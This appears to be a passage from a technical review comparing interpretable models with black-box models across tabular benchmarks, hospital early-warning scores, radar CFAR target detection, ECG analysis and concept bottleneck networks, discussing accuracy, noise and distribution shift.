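The usual remedy is to add a term for the pair, g₁₂(x₁, x₂), which a person can still read from a two-way chart. The explainable boosting machine, a widely used additive model that builds its curves from many small trees, can include such pairs. However, *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy on datasets where interactions among many inputs dominate.

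### Accuracy on ordinary test data

In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets, half for classification and half for predicting a number. Two of the alternatives, decision trees and linear or logistic regression, were also interpretable. The other five were black boxes, made up of two neural networks and three methods that combine many trees. The researchers tuned the models extensively, with 68,500 runs in all, so their comparison largely avoids the bias that arises when black boxes are tuned more carefully than other models.

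They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. This means that interpretable models are not always less accurate, though a black box may still be more accurate on a particular dataset. They tested by cross-validation within each dataset, so the result does not extend to degraded or shifted inputs.

Doohan and colleagues took a wider view by reviewing 143 papers that compared additive models with neural networks on 430 datasets. The original authors preferred the network on 27% of the datasets and the additive model on 19%, and they called 9% a draw. On 46% they gave no clear verdict, often because they were mainly interested in some other model. Doohan and colleagues therefore analysed the reported scores themselves. For papers that gave the root mean squared error (RMSE), a measure of the typical size of a prediction error, they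 calculated

log(RMSE of additive model / RMSE of network),

which is positive when the network does better. They made similar calculations for two other common measures and found no consistent winner on any of the three. On one of them, additive models had an advantage on small datasets until about 2017, and networks had a slight one on large datasets until about 2015. Both advantages have since faded.

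Results depended more on which paper they came from than on the dataset's size or field. Doohan and colleagues found that, after accounting for such factors, 76% to 97% of the remaining variation was between papers, and the rest was between datasets within a paper. They suggest that unreported choices, such as how researchers prepared the data and tuned the models, may explain this. A single paper's finding that one kind of model outperforms the other is therefore weak evidence about which kind is better.

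The networks in the review were also small. Among datasets with a reported number of hidden layers, 70% involved a network with only one. Among networks described in enough detail to count the parameters outside the input layer, half had 21 or fewer. Neural networks may also be the wrong comparison, because *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* reports that gradient-boosted trees generally do better on tabular data. Gradient boosting builds a long series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. Matching a small network is much less impressive than matching boosted trees. The review's statistical analysis also has no variable for noise, missing inputs or distribution shift, so it cannot show which kind of model handles them better.

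### Results that favour black boxes

On some datasets, simple readable models score clearly lower than black boxes. *XNNTab* (2025) compares two readable models, logistic regression and a decision tree, with three black boxes: a random forest (an average over many trees), XGBoost (a boosted-tree method), and a neural network. The scores are macro F1, which averages the F1 score over all classes and has a maximum of 1. On five of the seven datasets, the better readable model came within 0.05 of the best black box. On the other two, it scored 0.844 against 0.942 and 0.448 against 0.638. The gap between the two readable models could be even larger. On the first of those two datasets, the decision tree scored 0.844 and logistic regression only 0.476.

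The table also includes XNNTab's own model, a neural network that its developers class as fully interpretable. It scored 0.878 on the first difficult dataset and 0.634 on the second, closing about a third of the first gap and almost all of the second. Much of the loss therefore came from the simplicity of the two older models. The comparison includes no additive model, so it does not show whether one would have closed the gaps as well. The scores are for ordinary test data, apparently without added noise or shift.

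On 27 regression datasets, *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) found that separable models, which add up products of one-input curves, were the most accurate readable models on 13. The explainable boosting machine, an additive model, was the most accurate on only five. Multiplying curves lets several inputs interact, but it also removes the simple limit on how much an input error can change the prediction. The effect of a wrong breathing rate, for example, depends on the other readings, so an inspector can't find it from one curve.

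### Which readable models fail where

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared readable methods on 216 real datasets. It tested nine methods for regression and seven for classification. The results show how much performance depends on the choice of readable method, but they cannot show how much performance is lost by choosing a readable method over a black box, because the study included no black boxes.

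On the 137 regression datasets, the explainable boosting machine ranked first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, came next, along with a second additive model and a polynomial model. Ordinary decision trees and linear models did worse. On the 79 classification datasets, the explainable boosting machine led slightly and naive Bayes did badly, but the other methods' scores overlapped so heavily that they had no clear order.

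| Method | How it predicts | Where it did comparatively badly |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Weighted sum of the inputs | Curved relationships |
| Decision tree | A few yes-or-no questions | Nearly linear relationships |
| Nearest neighbours | Answers of the most similar stored examples | Many inputs and few examples |
| Symbolic regression | A short formula | Large datasets |
| Explainable boosting machine | Sum of curves, with some pairs | Many inputs and few examples, though less severely than nearest neighbours |
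| Optimised sparse tree | A small tree from a search over whole trees | Classes of very unequal size |
| Naive Bayes | Treats inputs as independent within each class | Most classification datasets |

In this benchmark, trees optimised by a full search were about as accurate as ordinary CART trees, with a slight advantage for the ordinary ones, even though CART rarely finds a near-best tree. The optimised trees were much smaller, which makes them easier to inspect, but they took up to a hundred times longer to train.

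Billa and colleagues also measured how often similar inputs led to different outcomes, which can be a sign of noisy outcomes. In regression, all methods did worse on datasets where this was common, and all except nearest neighbours declined by similar amounts. This noise was present in both training and testing. The benchmark provides even less evidence about missing values, because most interpretable methods cannot process them directly and the researchers deleted incomplete rows. Few of the datasets had many missing values anyway. An engineer would still need to decide what an additive model, for example, should add when a reading is missing.

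### Tests on shifted data

Two of these benchmarks include distribution shift. For regression, Billa and colleagues removed one quarter of the range of outcomes from training and tested the models on that quarter. For example, a model might learn from the cheapest three quarters of houses and then predict the prices of the most expensive ones. The overall ranking changed little, but decision trees and the polynomial model dropped. Lasso, a linear model that sets weak inputs' weights to zero, held up better.

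The trees' performance drops because a regression tree predicts an average of outcomes from its training data, so it can never give a price above the highest in that data. A polynomial has the opposite problem, because its curve can rise or fall steeply just outside the range of the data.

For classification, Billa and colleagues changed the share of positive cases in the test data by up to a factor of two. The rankings still overlapped too much to separate most of the methods. Rankings also stay the same if every model gets worse by the same amount, so they can fail to show a general decline.

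*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) compared an additive model with LightGBM, a black-box gradient-boosting method, under distribution shift. The additive model has a curve for every input and a term for every pair of inputs. On an existing collection of 300 datasets with ordinary test data, it ranked 11th of 29 models for regression and 7th of 32 for classification. LightGBM is among the best methods on that collection.

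To create the shift, they cut a connected region out of the middle of each dataset, trained the models on the data outside it and tested them on the data inside it. A search algorithm moved the region to find places where a simpler model predicted badly. The models were tested on unfamiliar combinations of inputs, but the relationship between inputs and outcomes stayed the same. A patient monitor would have the same problem if its training data included young patients with normal breathing and old patients with fast breathing, but no young patients with fast breathing.

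Dimitriadis and colleagues measured the fall in R² between ordinary test data and the removed region. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. They dropped datasets on which both models failed or both did very well, which left 22.

The additive model's R² fell less than LightGBM's on 18 of the 22 datasets. The average drop was 0.30 for the additive model and 0.55 for LightGBM. The size of the average difference, 0.247, is quite uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.49), and two datasets, on laptop prices and treasury data, account for more than half of it. The median difference was about 0.12. On one dataset, however, the additive model's R² fell by 0.67 more than LightGBM's.

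An additive model may have an advantage where there is no training data, such as for young patients who breathe fast. It can estimate the effect of fast breathing from older patients and the effect of youth from patients who breathe normally, then add the two. Boosted trees divide the data into boxes and tend to reuse values from the boxes nearest the gap. However, the additive model's advantage depends on the effects being additive. If fast breathing meant something different in a young patient, the model could assign high confidence to a wrong prediction.

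The result also describes the drop in accuracy, not the final accuracy. An average loss of 0.30 is serious for either model. The researchers created a gap in 40 datasets, and on 13 of them neither model did better inside the gap than guessing the average. They did not add sensor noise or remove individual readings. Finally, a term for every pair of inputs makes this model harder to read than the small example above. With 20 inputs, it has 20 curves and 190 two-way charts, which an inspector would find hard to keep in mind.

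### Hospital early-warning scores

Hospital records contain the gaps that benchmark designers usually remove from their data. Nurses take vital signs at intervals and doctors order blood tests when they see a reason to, so at any moment some readings are old and others are missing. An early-warning score combines the available readings into one number, and staff check on the patient when that number passes a threshold.

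Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared six early warning scores on 362,926 hospital stays by adults on ordinary wards at seven hospitals in the north-eastern United States between 2019 and 2023. The scores had to predict whether a patient would die on the ward or move directly from it to intensive care within the next 24 hours. One of these events occurred in 4.6% of the stays.

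Three of the scores are simple point systems: the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) and its successor, NEWS2. Each reading earns points according to the band it falls in, and the total determines whether to raise an alert. These scores are rule-based systems with the form of an additive model, but with steps instead of smooth curves.

The other three scores are proprietary: the Rothman Index, the Epic Deterioration Index and eCART. Edelson and colleagues call all three artificial intelligence, a label they apply to anything from logistic regression to neural networks. The comparison is therefore between simple public scores and more complex commercial ones, which may still be interpretable. At least one of the three, eCART, uses gradient-boosted trees, so it would be a black box even if it were public.

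The main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen case with deterioration gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For the last two columns of the table, Edelson and colleagues set each score's alert threshold so that its sensitivity was as close as possible to that of NEWS at 5 points.

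| Score | Type | AUROC | Patients who triggered an alert | Deteriorating patients detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | Machine-learned | 0.895 | 20.3% | 83.8% |
| NEWS2 | Points | 0.831 | 29.5% | 82.2% |
| NEWS | Points | 0.829 | 31.8% | 84.2% |
| Rothman Index | Proprietary AI | 0.828 | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Proprietary AI | 0.808 | 33.5% | 82.0% |
| MEWS | Points | 0.757 | 36.3% | 82.6% |

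Of the three commercial scores, only eCART clearly beat NEWS, detecting almost the same share of deteriorating patients with about 41,500 fewer patients triggering alerts. The Epic index alerted on more patients than NEWS and detected fewer of those who deteriorated. The Rothman Index had almost the same AUROC as NEWS, and it produced fewer alerts but missed many more deteriorating patients.

At a higher threshold, meant for urgent cases, eCART missed 3,982 of the 16,693 deteriorating patients and NEWS missed 5,455, even though eCART raised slightly fewer alerts. eCART's first warning came a median of 11 hours before the event, compared with 8 hours for NEWS and 1 hour for the Epic index. At the lower threshold, NEWS gave earlier warnings than eCART, with a median of 31 hours compared with 22.

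The individual hospitals provide a rough test of how the scores perform on different patients. One hospital had the oldest patients and the highest rates of death and transfer to intensive care. There, the Epic index had an AUROC of 0.727 and the Rothman Index 0.746, each about 0.08 below its overall figure. NEWS fell by 0.045 to 0.784, and eCART by 0.029 to 0.866. NEWS also had a higher AUROC than the Epic index at all seven hospitals. The simplest scores were therefore not all fragile. eCART, the most complex score, had the highest AUROC at every hospital and was among the most stable.

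Some features of the study may have favoured eCART. At least one author is affiliated with AgileMD, the company behind eCART. Staff could also see the Rothman and Epic scores while treating patients, whereas the researchers calculated eCART and the point scores afterwards. If an Epic alert led a doctor to prevent a deterioration, the alert would count as a false alarm. Edelson and colleagues found similar results at hospitals with and without mobile alerts, which makes this effect a less likely explanation for the gap.

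Edelson and colleagues cite other studies, at the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt University, in which the Epic index instead appeared to beat NEWS. Those studies defined deterioration differently. Vanderbilt's definition included calls to a rapid response team, and a high Epic score may itself have prompted some of those calls.

*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, which describes how eCART's developers built and tested it, also shows an advantage over NEWS. On about 133 million past scores, the current version had an AUROC of 0.834 and NEWS had 0.766. An earlier version of eCART reached 0.775. That version was therefore only slightly better than NEWS, a paper chart, and most of the gain came with the later model.

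Part of that gain may come from extra information. Edelson and colleagues point out that eCART uses dozens of additional inputs, many of which describe trends. Two of its most important inputs are the highest breathing rate and the lowest systolic pressure of the past 24 hours, and none of the other five scores includes either. Trends help distinguish a patient who is getting worse from one whose readings are always unusual. Edelson and colleagues also mention that gradient boosting can handle missing values and interactions between inputs.

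A hospital could add a 24-hour maximum to a point score or an additive model without making it hard to read. None of the six scores is a readable model that uses eCART's inputs, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of more data from the benefit of a more complex model. Edelson and colleagues also did not vary the amount of missing data, so their results show how each score performs with the gaps that ordinary care leaves, but not how quickly performance would decline if a monitor failed or staff took readings less often.

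## Hand-written signal processing against neural networks: radar and heart traces

Radar echoes and electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, allow a more direct comparison than the hospital scores, because hand-written software and a neural network can start from the same raw signal. Raw signals should favour the network, but engineers have refined hand-written detectors for both kinds of signal over decades, and many of those detectors estimate the current noise level instead of assuming it.

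### How a radar adjusts its threshold to the noise

A radar transmits a pulse, measures the power that returns from each interval of distance, called a cell, and tests whether that power comes from a target or only from the background. The background consists of receiver noise and clutter, which is unwanted echoes from sources such as waves and rain. A fixed threshold, like the one in the braking example, would produce more false alarms whenever the background became stronger.

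Constant-false-alarm-rate (CFAR) detection measures the background around each cell it tests. The simplest form averages the power in N reference cells, half on each side of the tested cell, and reports a target if the tested cell's power exceeds α times that average. It skips a few guard cells next to the tested cell because a target's own echo can spill into them.

The multiple α depends on the false-alarm probability P that the engineer will accept. Suppose the background power in each cell is independent and follows an exponential distribution with mean μ, as ordinary receiver noise does. An empty cell then exceeds a threshold T with probability e^(−T/μ). An engineer who knew μ could set T = μ ln(1/P), which is 13.8μ when P is one in a million.

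The detector has only an estimate of μ, namely S/N, where S is the total power in the reference cells. Its threshold is αS/N, so for a given S the false-alarm probability is e^(−αS/(Nμ)). The overall probability is the average of this expression over all values of S. Since S is a sum of N independent powers, the average is a product of N equal factors, one for each cell. For an exponential distribution, each factor equals 1/(1 + α/N). Therefore

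P = (1 + α/N)^(−N), which gives α = N(P^(−1/N) − 1).

The mean μ cancels out, so the false-alarm probability stays at P whether the background is weak or strong. With N = 16 and P = 10^(−6), P^(−1/N) = 10^(6/16) ≈ 2.37, and α ≈ 16 × 1.37 ≈ 22. This is well above 13.8 because 16 cells give only a rough estimate of the background. With 64 cells the multiple would fall to 15.4, but a wider window is more likely to include something other than uniform background.

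### Clutter edges and neighbouring targets

The derivation assumes that every reference cell has the same background as the tested cell and that none of them contains a target. The table shows what happens to the 16-cell detector when one of these assumptions fails.

| Surroundings of the tested cell | Average threshold, as a multiple of the background in that cell | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform background | 22 | One false alarm in a million |
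| Just inside clutter ten times as strong as the noise beside it | 12 | One false alarm in about 2,800 |
| Just outside the same clutter | 121 | The detector usually misses an echo 60 times the noise |
| One reference cell holds an echo 100 times the noise | 158 | The detector misses a second echo of the same strength |

In the second row, eight reference cells lie in the quiet region. Each contributes a factor of 1/1.14 to the false-alarm probability instead of 1/2.37, so false alarms are about 360 times as frequent as the design allows. The result in the last row occurs because each reference cell adds α/N, or 1.37, times its own power to the threshold. Two steady echoes of equal strength, however strong, therefore hide each other whenever each lies among the other's reference cells.

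Ordered-statistic CFAR reduces this masking. It sorts the reference cells from weakest to strongest and uses the one at a fixed rank, such as the 12th of 16, so a single strong echo hardly changes the estimate. The rule is still short enough to read, though the threshold is a different multiple of the estimate. At a clutter edge, the 12th-ranked cell usually comes from the clutter. This prevents most of the extra false alarms just inside the edge, but the detector still misses weak targets just outside it.

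Real backgrounds may not be exponential either. According to *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (2026), sea and ground clutter has more extreme values than standard models allow and changes from one scan to the next. The false-alarm rate also becomes harder to control when the reference samples are too few or contain outliers. *Super-Resolution of Range-Doppler Maps* (2026) reports that a radar's electronics may introduce noise that violates the assumption.

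A more elaborate hand-written model can make the guarantee hold in more conditions. The model-based detector in *Adaptive Radar Detection in joint Range and Azimuth* (2025) used a threshold calculated for a single setting, yet kept its false-alarm rate at almost exactly one in 1,000 as the simulated clutter varied in strength and correlation. The result covers only the range of clutter that was simulated.

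### Networks trained on radar signals

Bauw (2026), in *Detecting radar targets swarms in range profiles*, tested a case that is hard for cell averaging. Each simulated recording had 1,000 cells and up to 119 targets, as a swarm of drones might produce. The hand-written method applied a matched filter, which compares the received signal with the transmitted pulse, and then CFAR with 20 reference cells and a design false-alarm rate of one in 1,000. These settings put the detection threshold at 8.25 times the average of the reference cells, so three equally strong echoes among those cells are enough to hide a fourth. The neural network scored each cell from 0 to 1 using the whole unfiltered recording.

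Bauw trained the network once on a narrow set of about 206,000 recordings, and again on a broader set of about 919,000 that included a second bandwidth and recordings without targets. The test recordings used echo strengths and noise levels that were in neither set, and some also used a narrower bandwidth that the network had not been trained on.

| Test recordings | Written detector: targets found | Network, narrow training | Network, broader training |
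|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14.7% | 12.6% | 17.6% |
| Strong echoes | 17.1% | 22.4% | 27.8% |
| Weak echoes | 12.2% | 2.8% | 7.5% |
| Lower noise | 15.7% | 13.1% | 18.5% |
| Higher noise | 13.7% | 12.1% | 16.7% |
| Original bandwidth | 25.7% | 23.8% | 28.5% |
| Unfamiliar bandwidth | 3.6% | 1.4% | 6.7% |

With broader training, the network found more targets overall, but it was much more sensitive to echo strength. Going from strong to weak echoes reduced its detections by 73%, compared with 29% for the hand-written detector. The network had trained only on echoes at least five times as strong as the weak ones, while the CFAR threshold adapts to the local power without training. Doubling the noise reduced both methods' detections by only about a tenth, even though both noise levels tested were above anything in the training data. An engineer therefore could not have predicted the network's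 response to one kind of unfamiliar input from its response to the other.

The two methods also had different false-alarm rates. The written detector's rate stayed between 1.0 and 1.6 per 1,000 empty cells, close to its design value, while the broadly trained network's was about 1 per 100,000. The network's threshold of 0.5 was arbitrary, and lowering it would have increased both detections and false alarms. At equal false-alarm rates, the network's overall lead would therefore probably be larger and its deficit on weak echoes smaller.

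Bauw did little tuning of either method. The paper tested only one form of CFAR, which works poorly on dense groups of targets. The network trained for a fixed period, although the validation results suggested that it had begun to overfit. Each method also had information the other lacked, since the network could use the whole recording and the matched filter used the exact shape of the transmitted pulse. The simulation included only one radar, so the results don't show how well either method would work with different hardware.

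### Road radar and a laser reference

Roldan, Palffy and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Automotive Radar Detector using the RaDelft Dataset*, compared the two approaches on real recordings. They drove a car with a radar and a laser scanner through seven scenes in Delft and used the laser points as the correct answers. They trained the network on five scenes and kept the other two, recorded with the same car and radar in the same city, for testing.

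Roads are difficult for CFAR because targets vary so much in size. A nearby bus fills many cells and can spread into its own reference cells, while a distant pedestrian may occupy only one. Roldan and colleagues tried several hand-written detectors and reported the best, an ordered-statistic version, so they tested the hand-written approach more carefully than Bauw did.

In three dimensions, the network detected 62% of the occupied cells and the hand-written detector 0.4%. Their false-alarm rates were 2.77% and 0.015%, respectively. About 1% of all cells contained a target, so roughly 18% of the network's reports were correct, compared with 22% of the hand-written detector's. The network's reports were therefore no more reliable, but it made about 180 times as many. Much of the difference in detection could come from where each method's threshold was set.

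A second test ignored height, which this radar measures badly. The network detected 75% of occupied cells with 1.1% false alarms, while the hand-written detector detected 12% with 3.1% false alarms. A difference in thresholds cannot explain this gap, because the network did better on both measures.

Part of the gap still comes from how the test defines a correct answer. A misalignment of a few centimetres between radar and laser can turn a correct detection into both a miss and a false alarm. The network can learn such an offset from its training data, but the written detector cannot correct for it. The scoring also treats a car that appears slightly too large the same as one that does not exist. Roldan and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the distance between the radar and laser points. By that measure, the error in the second test was 2.9 m for the network and 4.1 m for the written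 detector, a much smaller difference than in the detection rates.

The network also combined three successive radar frames. Limiting it to one frame reduced its detection rate in three dimensions from 62% to 58%, and removing the information about target speed reduced it to 50%. Some of the network's advantage therefore comes from having more information, and a hand-written detector could also use successive frames.

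*RaUF* (2026) reports strong performance in previously unseen places, but only after fine-tuning the network on data from them. This result shows how well the network can adapt when engineers have recordings from the new place, which they may not have when conditions change during a drive.

Networks that perform equally well in easy scenes can differ greatly in harder ones. *CFARNet* (2025) compared a purpose-built radar network with YOLO, a general object-detection network. When targets were well separated, both had a 90th-percentile distance error of about half a metre. With five targets, the error was 0.85 m for the purpose-built network and 17 m for YOLO. In an example with three close targets, conventional CFAR missed one.

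### Controlling a network's false alarms

A plain neural network has no equivalent of the cancellation of μ in the CFAR formula, so its false-alarm rate may change with the background. *CFARnet* (2022), a separate project despite its name, adds a training penalty for differences in the false-alarm rate between backgrounds. This encourages a constant rate in the simulated conditions but does not prove that the rate stays constant outside them.

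Engineers usually set a network's threshold by counting false alarms on recordings without targets. *Radar Detection through Rectified Flow Matching* (2026) uses 10,000 such samples for a rate of one in 100, which should produce about 100 false alarms. At a rate of one in a million, the same number of samples would produce an average of 0.01. An engineer would need about three million independent samples with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million. CFAR avoids this count by assuming a form for the noise, but the engineer then has to check that assumption.

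The sea-radar detector in *When marine radar target detection meets pretrained large language models* (2025) sets its threshold using the clutter in the test set, which guarantees its false-alarm rate of 0.2% on that set. The test therefore cannot show whether the rate would hold on recordings from another day or another sea.

A neural network can be more stable than a hand-written detector when the clutter changes. *Neural Network-Based Multi-Target Detection within Correlated Heavy-Tailed Clutter* (2022) set thresholds for a network and two hand-written CFAR detectors on one set of simulated clutter, then changed how spiky the clutter was. The network's false-alarm rate changed much less than those of the CFAR detectors. CFAR compensates for changes in the strength of the background, but its formula assumes a fixed distribution shape, and spikier clutter changes that shape.

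### How ECG software reaches a diagnosis

Each heartbeat normally leaves a small bump on the trace called the P wave, then a sharp spike called the QRS complex as the main pumping chambers activate, and then the broader T wave as they recover. Conventional software finds the spikes first. *QRS detection in single-lead, telehealth electrocardiogram signals* (Kristof, Kapsecker and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps of 18 open-source detectors. The widely used Pan–Tompkins method filters out slow drift and fast interference, calculates the slope of the signal, squares it so that steep sections stand out, and averages the result over a short moving window. It reports a beat when that average exceeds an adaptive threshold, then briefly ignores the signal to avoid counting the same beat twice.

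Once the software has located the spikes, it can search before and after each one for the other waves. It then measures their heights and durations and the intervals between them, and compares these with diagnostic criteria. For example, an interval of more than 200 ms from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex indicates first-degree heart block, a delay in the signal that triggers each beat. A person can apply written rules like this one to the measurements. *Artificial intelligence for electrocardiographic diagnosis of perioperative myocardial ischaemia*, a review of 177 studies, describes such rules as highly interpretable and easy to audit.

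A measurement error can change the diagnosis. The QT interval runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, and software commonly corrects it for heart rate by dividing it by the square root of the time between beats in seconds. With a QT of 400 ms and 0.8 seconds between beats, the corrected value is 447 ms. If the software places the end of the T wave 20 ms too late, the corrected value rises to 470 ms. With a cutoff of 460 ms, that error would change a normal result into a prolonged QT interval, a sign of increased risk of dangerous heart rhythms.

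Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, show where such software goes wrong in practice. They examined 159,630 reports from GE's rule-based program at one medical centre in Los Angeles and found that doctors had changed 31% of them. Among the changed reports, doctors removed "anterior infarct" (damage to the front of the heart) from 45% of those that contained it and "inferior infarct" from 32%. Those shares would be lower across all reports, since they exclude reports that doctors left unchanged. The most common addition was "prolonged QT interval", in 2,565 reports.

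Doctors edited the program's text without reading the traces independently, so they may have accepted some of its errors. Chiu and colleagues found that less experienced doctors changed fewer reports. The figures are therefore likely to undercount the program's errors, especially missed abnormalities, because a doctor has to notice these without help from the report.

The share of changed reports fell from 42% in 2011–12 to 18% in 2023, as the hospital moved to newer versions of the program. The decline was uneven and may partly reflect changes in who reviewed the reports, but it suggests that the age of the hand-written software matters when comparing it with a neural network. Chiu and colleagues also cite a 2021 study in which a neural network's reports needed fewer major corrections than those from GE's program.

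### Networks and rules on the same heart traces

De Guio, Rienstra and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced detection of atrial fibrillation in single-lead electrocardiograms*, compared a commercial neural network with a rule-based method for detecting atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm that increases the risk of stroke. They tested both on 8,528 short recordings from a handheld device. The network had not trained on any recordings from this dataset.

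The network found 84% of the atrial fibrillation cases and the rules found 49%. The network's detections were correct 78% of the time, compared with 58% for the rules. The dataset's original labels marked about 89 in every 1,000 recordings as atrial fibrillation. At that rate, the network would miss about 14 cases per 1,000 recordings and raise 21 false alarms, while the rules would miss 46 and raise 32.

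The size of this gap is weaker evidence about rules in general, because De Guio and colleagues did not test the complete published method, which measures variation in the time between heartbeats and passes the result to a trained classifier. The classifier was proprietary, so they replaced it with a simple threshold. The network, by contrast, came from a company that had recordings from more than 300,000 patients for training and internal checks, and that employed several of the study's authors.

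The labels may also have favoured the network slightly. A committee of cardiologists reviewed the recordings where the network disagreed with the original labels, but the study describes no similar review for the rules. The committee's corrections raised the share of cases the network found from 83.3% to only 84.2%, so this bias cannot explain most of the gap.

*Deep learning-based analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms in school-age children* tested a neural network and conventional software on about 310 ECGs and shows how much the results depend on the threshold.

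| Method and setting | Overall accuracy | Abnormal ECGs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software | 57% | 95% |
| Network at the threshold that best balanced its errors | 83% | 79% |
| Network at the conventional software's detection rate | 52% | 95% |

At its own threshold, the network was much more accurate but missed 21% of the abnormal ECGs, compared with 5% for the conventional software. When the researchers lowered the network's threshold so that it detected as many abnormal ECGs as the software, it was no longer more accurate. The software's lead of five percentage points was within the statistical uncertainty. The network's original 83% accuracy would have been a misleading reason to choose it for screening, where a missed heart problem may matter more than an unnecessary check.

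*Reducing the burden of inconclusive smart device single-lead ECG tracings* tested one AI algorithm on 206 recordings from each of four consumer devices, including an Apple Watch. The algorithm detected 86% to 91% of cases and correctly cleared 94% to 97% of people without the condition. The manufacturers' algorithms detected 67% to 82% and cleared 77% to 83%. This is evidence that a learned system can work across sensors, but it doesn't show whether learned methods are better than hand-written ones, because the manufacturers' algorithms may also contain trained parts.

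### Noisy recordings made outside the clinic

ECGs that people record themselves, often with dry metal contacts and no supervision, are noisier. Kristof and colleagues ran 18 hand-written beat detectors on recordings from clinics and homes. Twelve reached an F1 score of at least 0.96 on the supervised recordings, but the best three reached only 0.78 to 0.84 on poor-quality home recordings. Atrial fibrillation made little difference, so noise was a much greater problem for these detectors than irregular rhythm.

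A missed beat can also make a steady heartbeat look irregular. If a heart beats every 0.8 seconds and the software misses one beat, it records an interval of 1.6 seconds. A 30-second recording contains about 38 beats, so a detector that misses a fifth of them would leave seven or eight such gaps. A rule based on irregular intervals, like the one De Guio and colleagues tested, could then report atrial fibrillation in a healthy person. Kristof and colleagues recommend identifying low-quality recordings before using the results in clinical decisions.

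One of the two best detectors, from the University of New South Wales, may also have benefited from tuning on one of the two home-recording datasets, because the detector and that dataset came from the same earlier project. The study included no neural detectors.

Standard tests hide part of the weakness. Porr and Macfarlane (2024), in *A new QRS detector stress test combining temporal jitter and F-score (JF)*, argue that almost every detector scores close to 100% because the usual recordings are free of noise and the tests accept large timing errors. When Reklewski and Augustyniak (2025), in *How the Level of Noise Affects Temporal Accuracy of a QRS Detector*, reduced the accepted timing error from 97 ms to 86 ms, one popular detector's error rate rose from 8% to 67%. Some of the timing error may be a constant delay, which would cancel out when software subtracts one beat time from the next,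 but they concluded that the timings were too inaccurate to use directly.

Neural networks that detect heartbeats can also depend on hand-written signal processing. *DENS-ECG* (2020) describes a network that reached an F1 score of 99.6% on a standard dataset when a conventional filter cleaned the signal first, and 95.8% without the filter. On a second dataset, the unfiltered score was 91.9%, more than seven points lower than with filtering. Learned cleaning can help too. *From wrist to heart*, a review of wearable ECGs, cites a study in which a network that removed noise from armband recordings raised beat-detection accuracy from 61% to 92%. According to the review, most such studies measure signal quality, and the effect on false alerts or treatment is still uncertain.

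The largest recent test on long heart recordings compared a network with technicians rather than with hand-written software. Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, used recordings from 14,606 patients who wore a monitor for an average of two weeks. Both the network and 167 certified technicians labelled the recordings, and panels of cardiologists judged a sample of 5,235 events that either had identified.

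The network missed a critical rhythm problem in 3.2 of every 1,000 patients, compared with 44.3 for the technicians. It also raised more false alarms, 12 per 1,000 days of recording compared with the technicians' 5. Because the cardiologists saw only events that the network or the technicians had flagged, the study could not count problems that both missed. Some of the authors worked for the company behind the network.

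These averages hide large differences between rhythms. The network was right 82% of the time when it reported atrial fibrillation lasting at least 30 seconds. For ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal rhythm, it detected 98% of episodes, while the technicians detected 64%. But only 27% of its reports of ventricular tachycardia were correct, compared with 68% of the technicians' reports.

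An automated reader can also fail by missing disease, which is harder to notice. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence-based electrocardiogram analysis tools in patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* tested an AI-based ECG reader on 681 people with a disease that thickens the heart muscle and usually alters the ECG. The tool reported no abnormality in 82% of them, so a doctor who saw only its output could not have distinguished those patients from people with healthy hearts. It correctly ruled out bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, in more than 99% of the patients who did not have it.

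## Perturbation tests of interpretable neural networks

Concept bottleneck models partly solve Salay and Czarnecki's grounding problem, that nobody can define legs or torsos in pixels. A neural network learns to recognise these parts from labelled examples, and a short, readable formula combines its outputs. Prototype networks instead compare parts of a new image with stored parts of training images. Both need a learned feature extractor to process the raw pixels, so the fairest comparison is with a black-box network that has the same extractor.

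### How the two kinds of network reach an answer

Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, describe a concept bottleneck model as two functions applied in turn:

ŷ = f(g(x)).

The concept encoder g is a neural network that gives the image x a score for each named concept. The label predictor f turns those scores into an answer, often by a weighted sum. Suppose a pedestrian detector starts from −6 and adds each concept's score multiplied by its weight.

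| Concept | Weight | Score in a clear image | Score in light fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 3 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Torso | 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Upright | 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The total of 1.15 in the clear image converts to a probability of 76%, and the total of −0.65 in fog converts to 34%. An inspector can see that the score for legs caused the drop. If someone can make out the legs in the foggy image, they can set that score to 1, which raises the probability to 81%. Researchers call this correction a concept intervention.

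The encoder is as opaque as any other neural network, so the inspector still can't see why it gave the legs 0.30. As in an additive model, an error in one concept has a limited effect, here at most 3 points. But all the concepts depend on the same features, so fog can easily disturb several concepts at once.

Developers can train the encoder and the label predictor together or one after the other, but both methods need training images with labels for every concept. A post-hoc bottleneck takes less work. The developer takes a finished network, leaves its parameters unchanged and finds a direction among its internal features that corresponds to each concept. An image's concept score then depends on how far its features lie in that direction.

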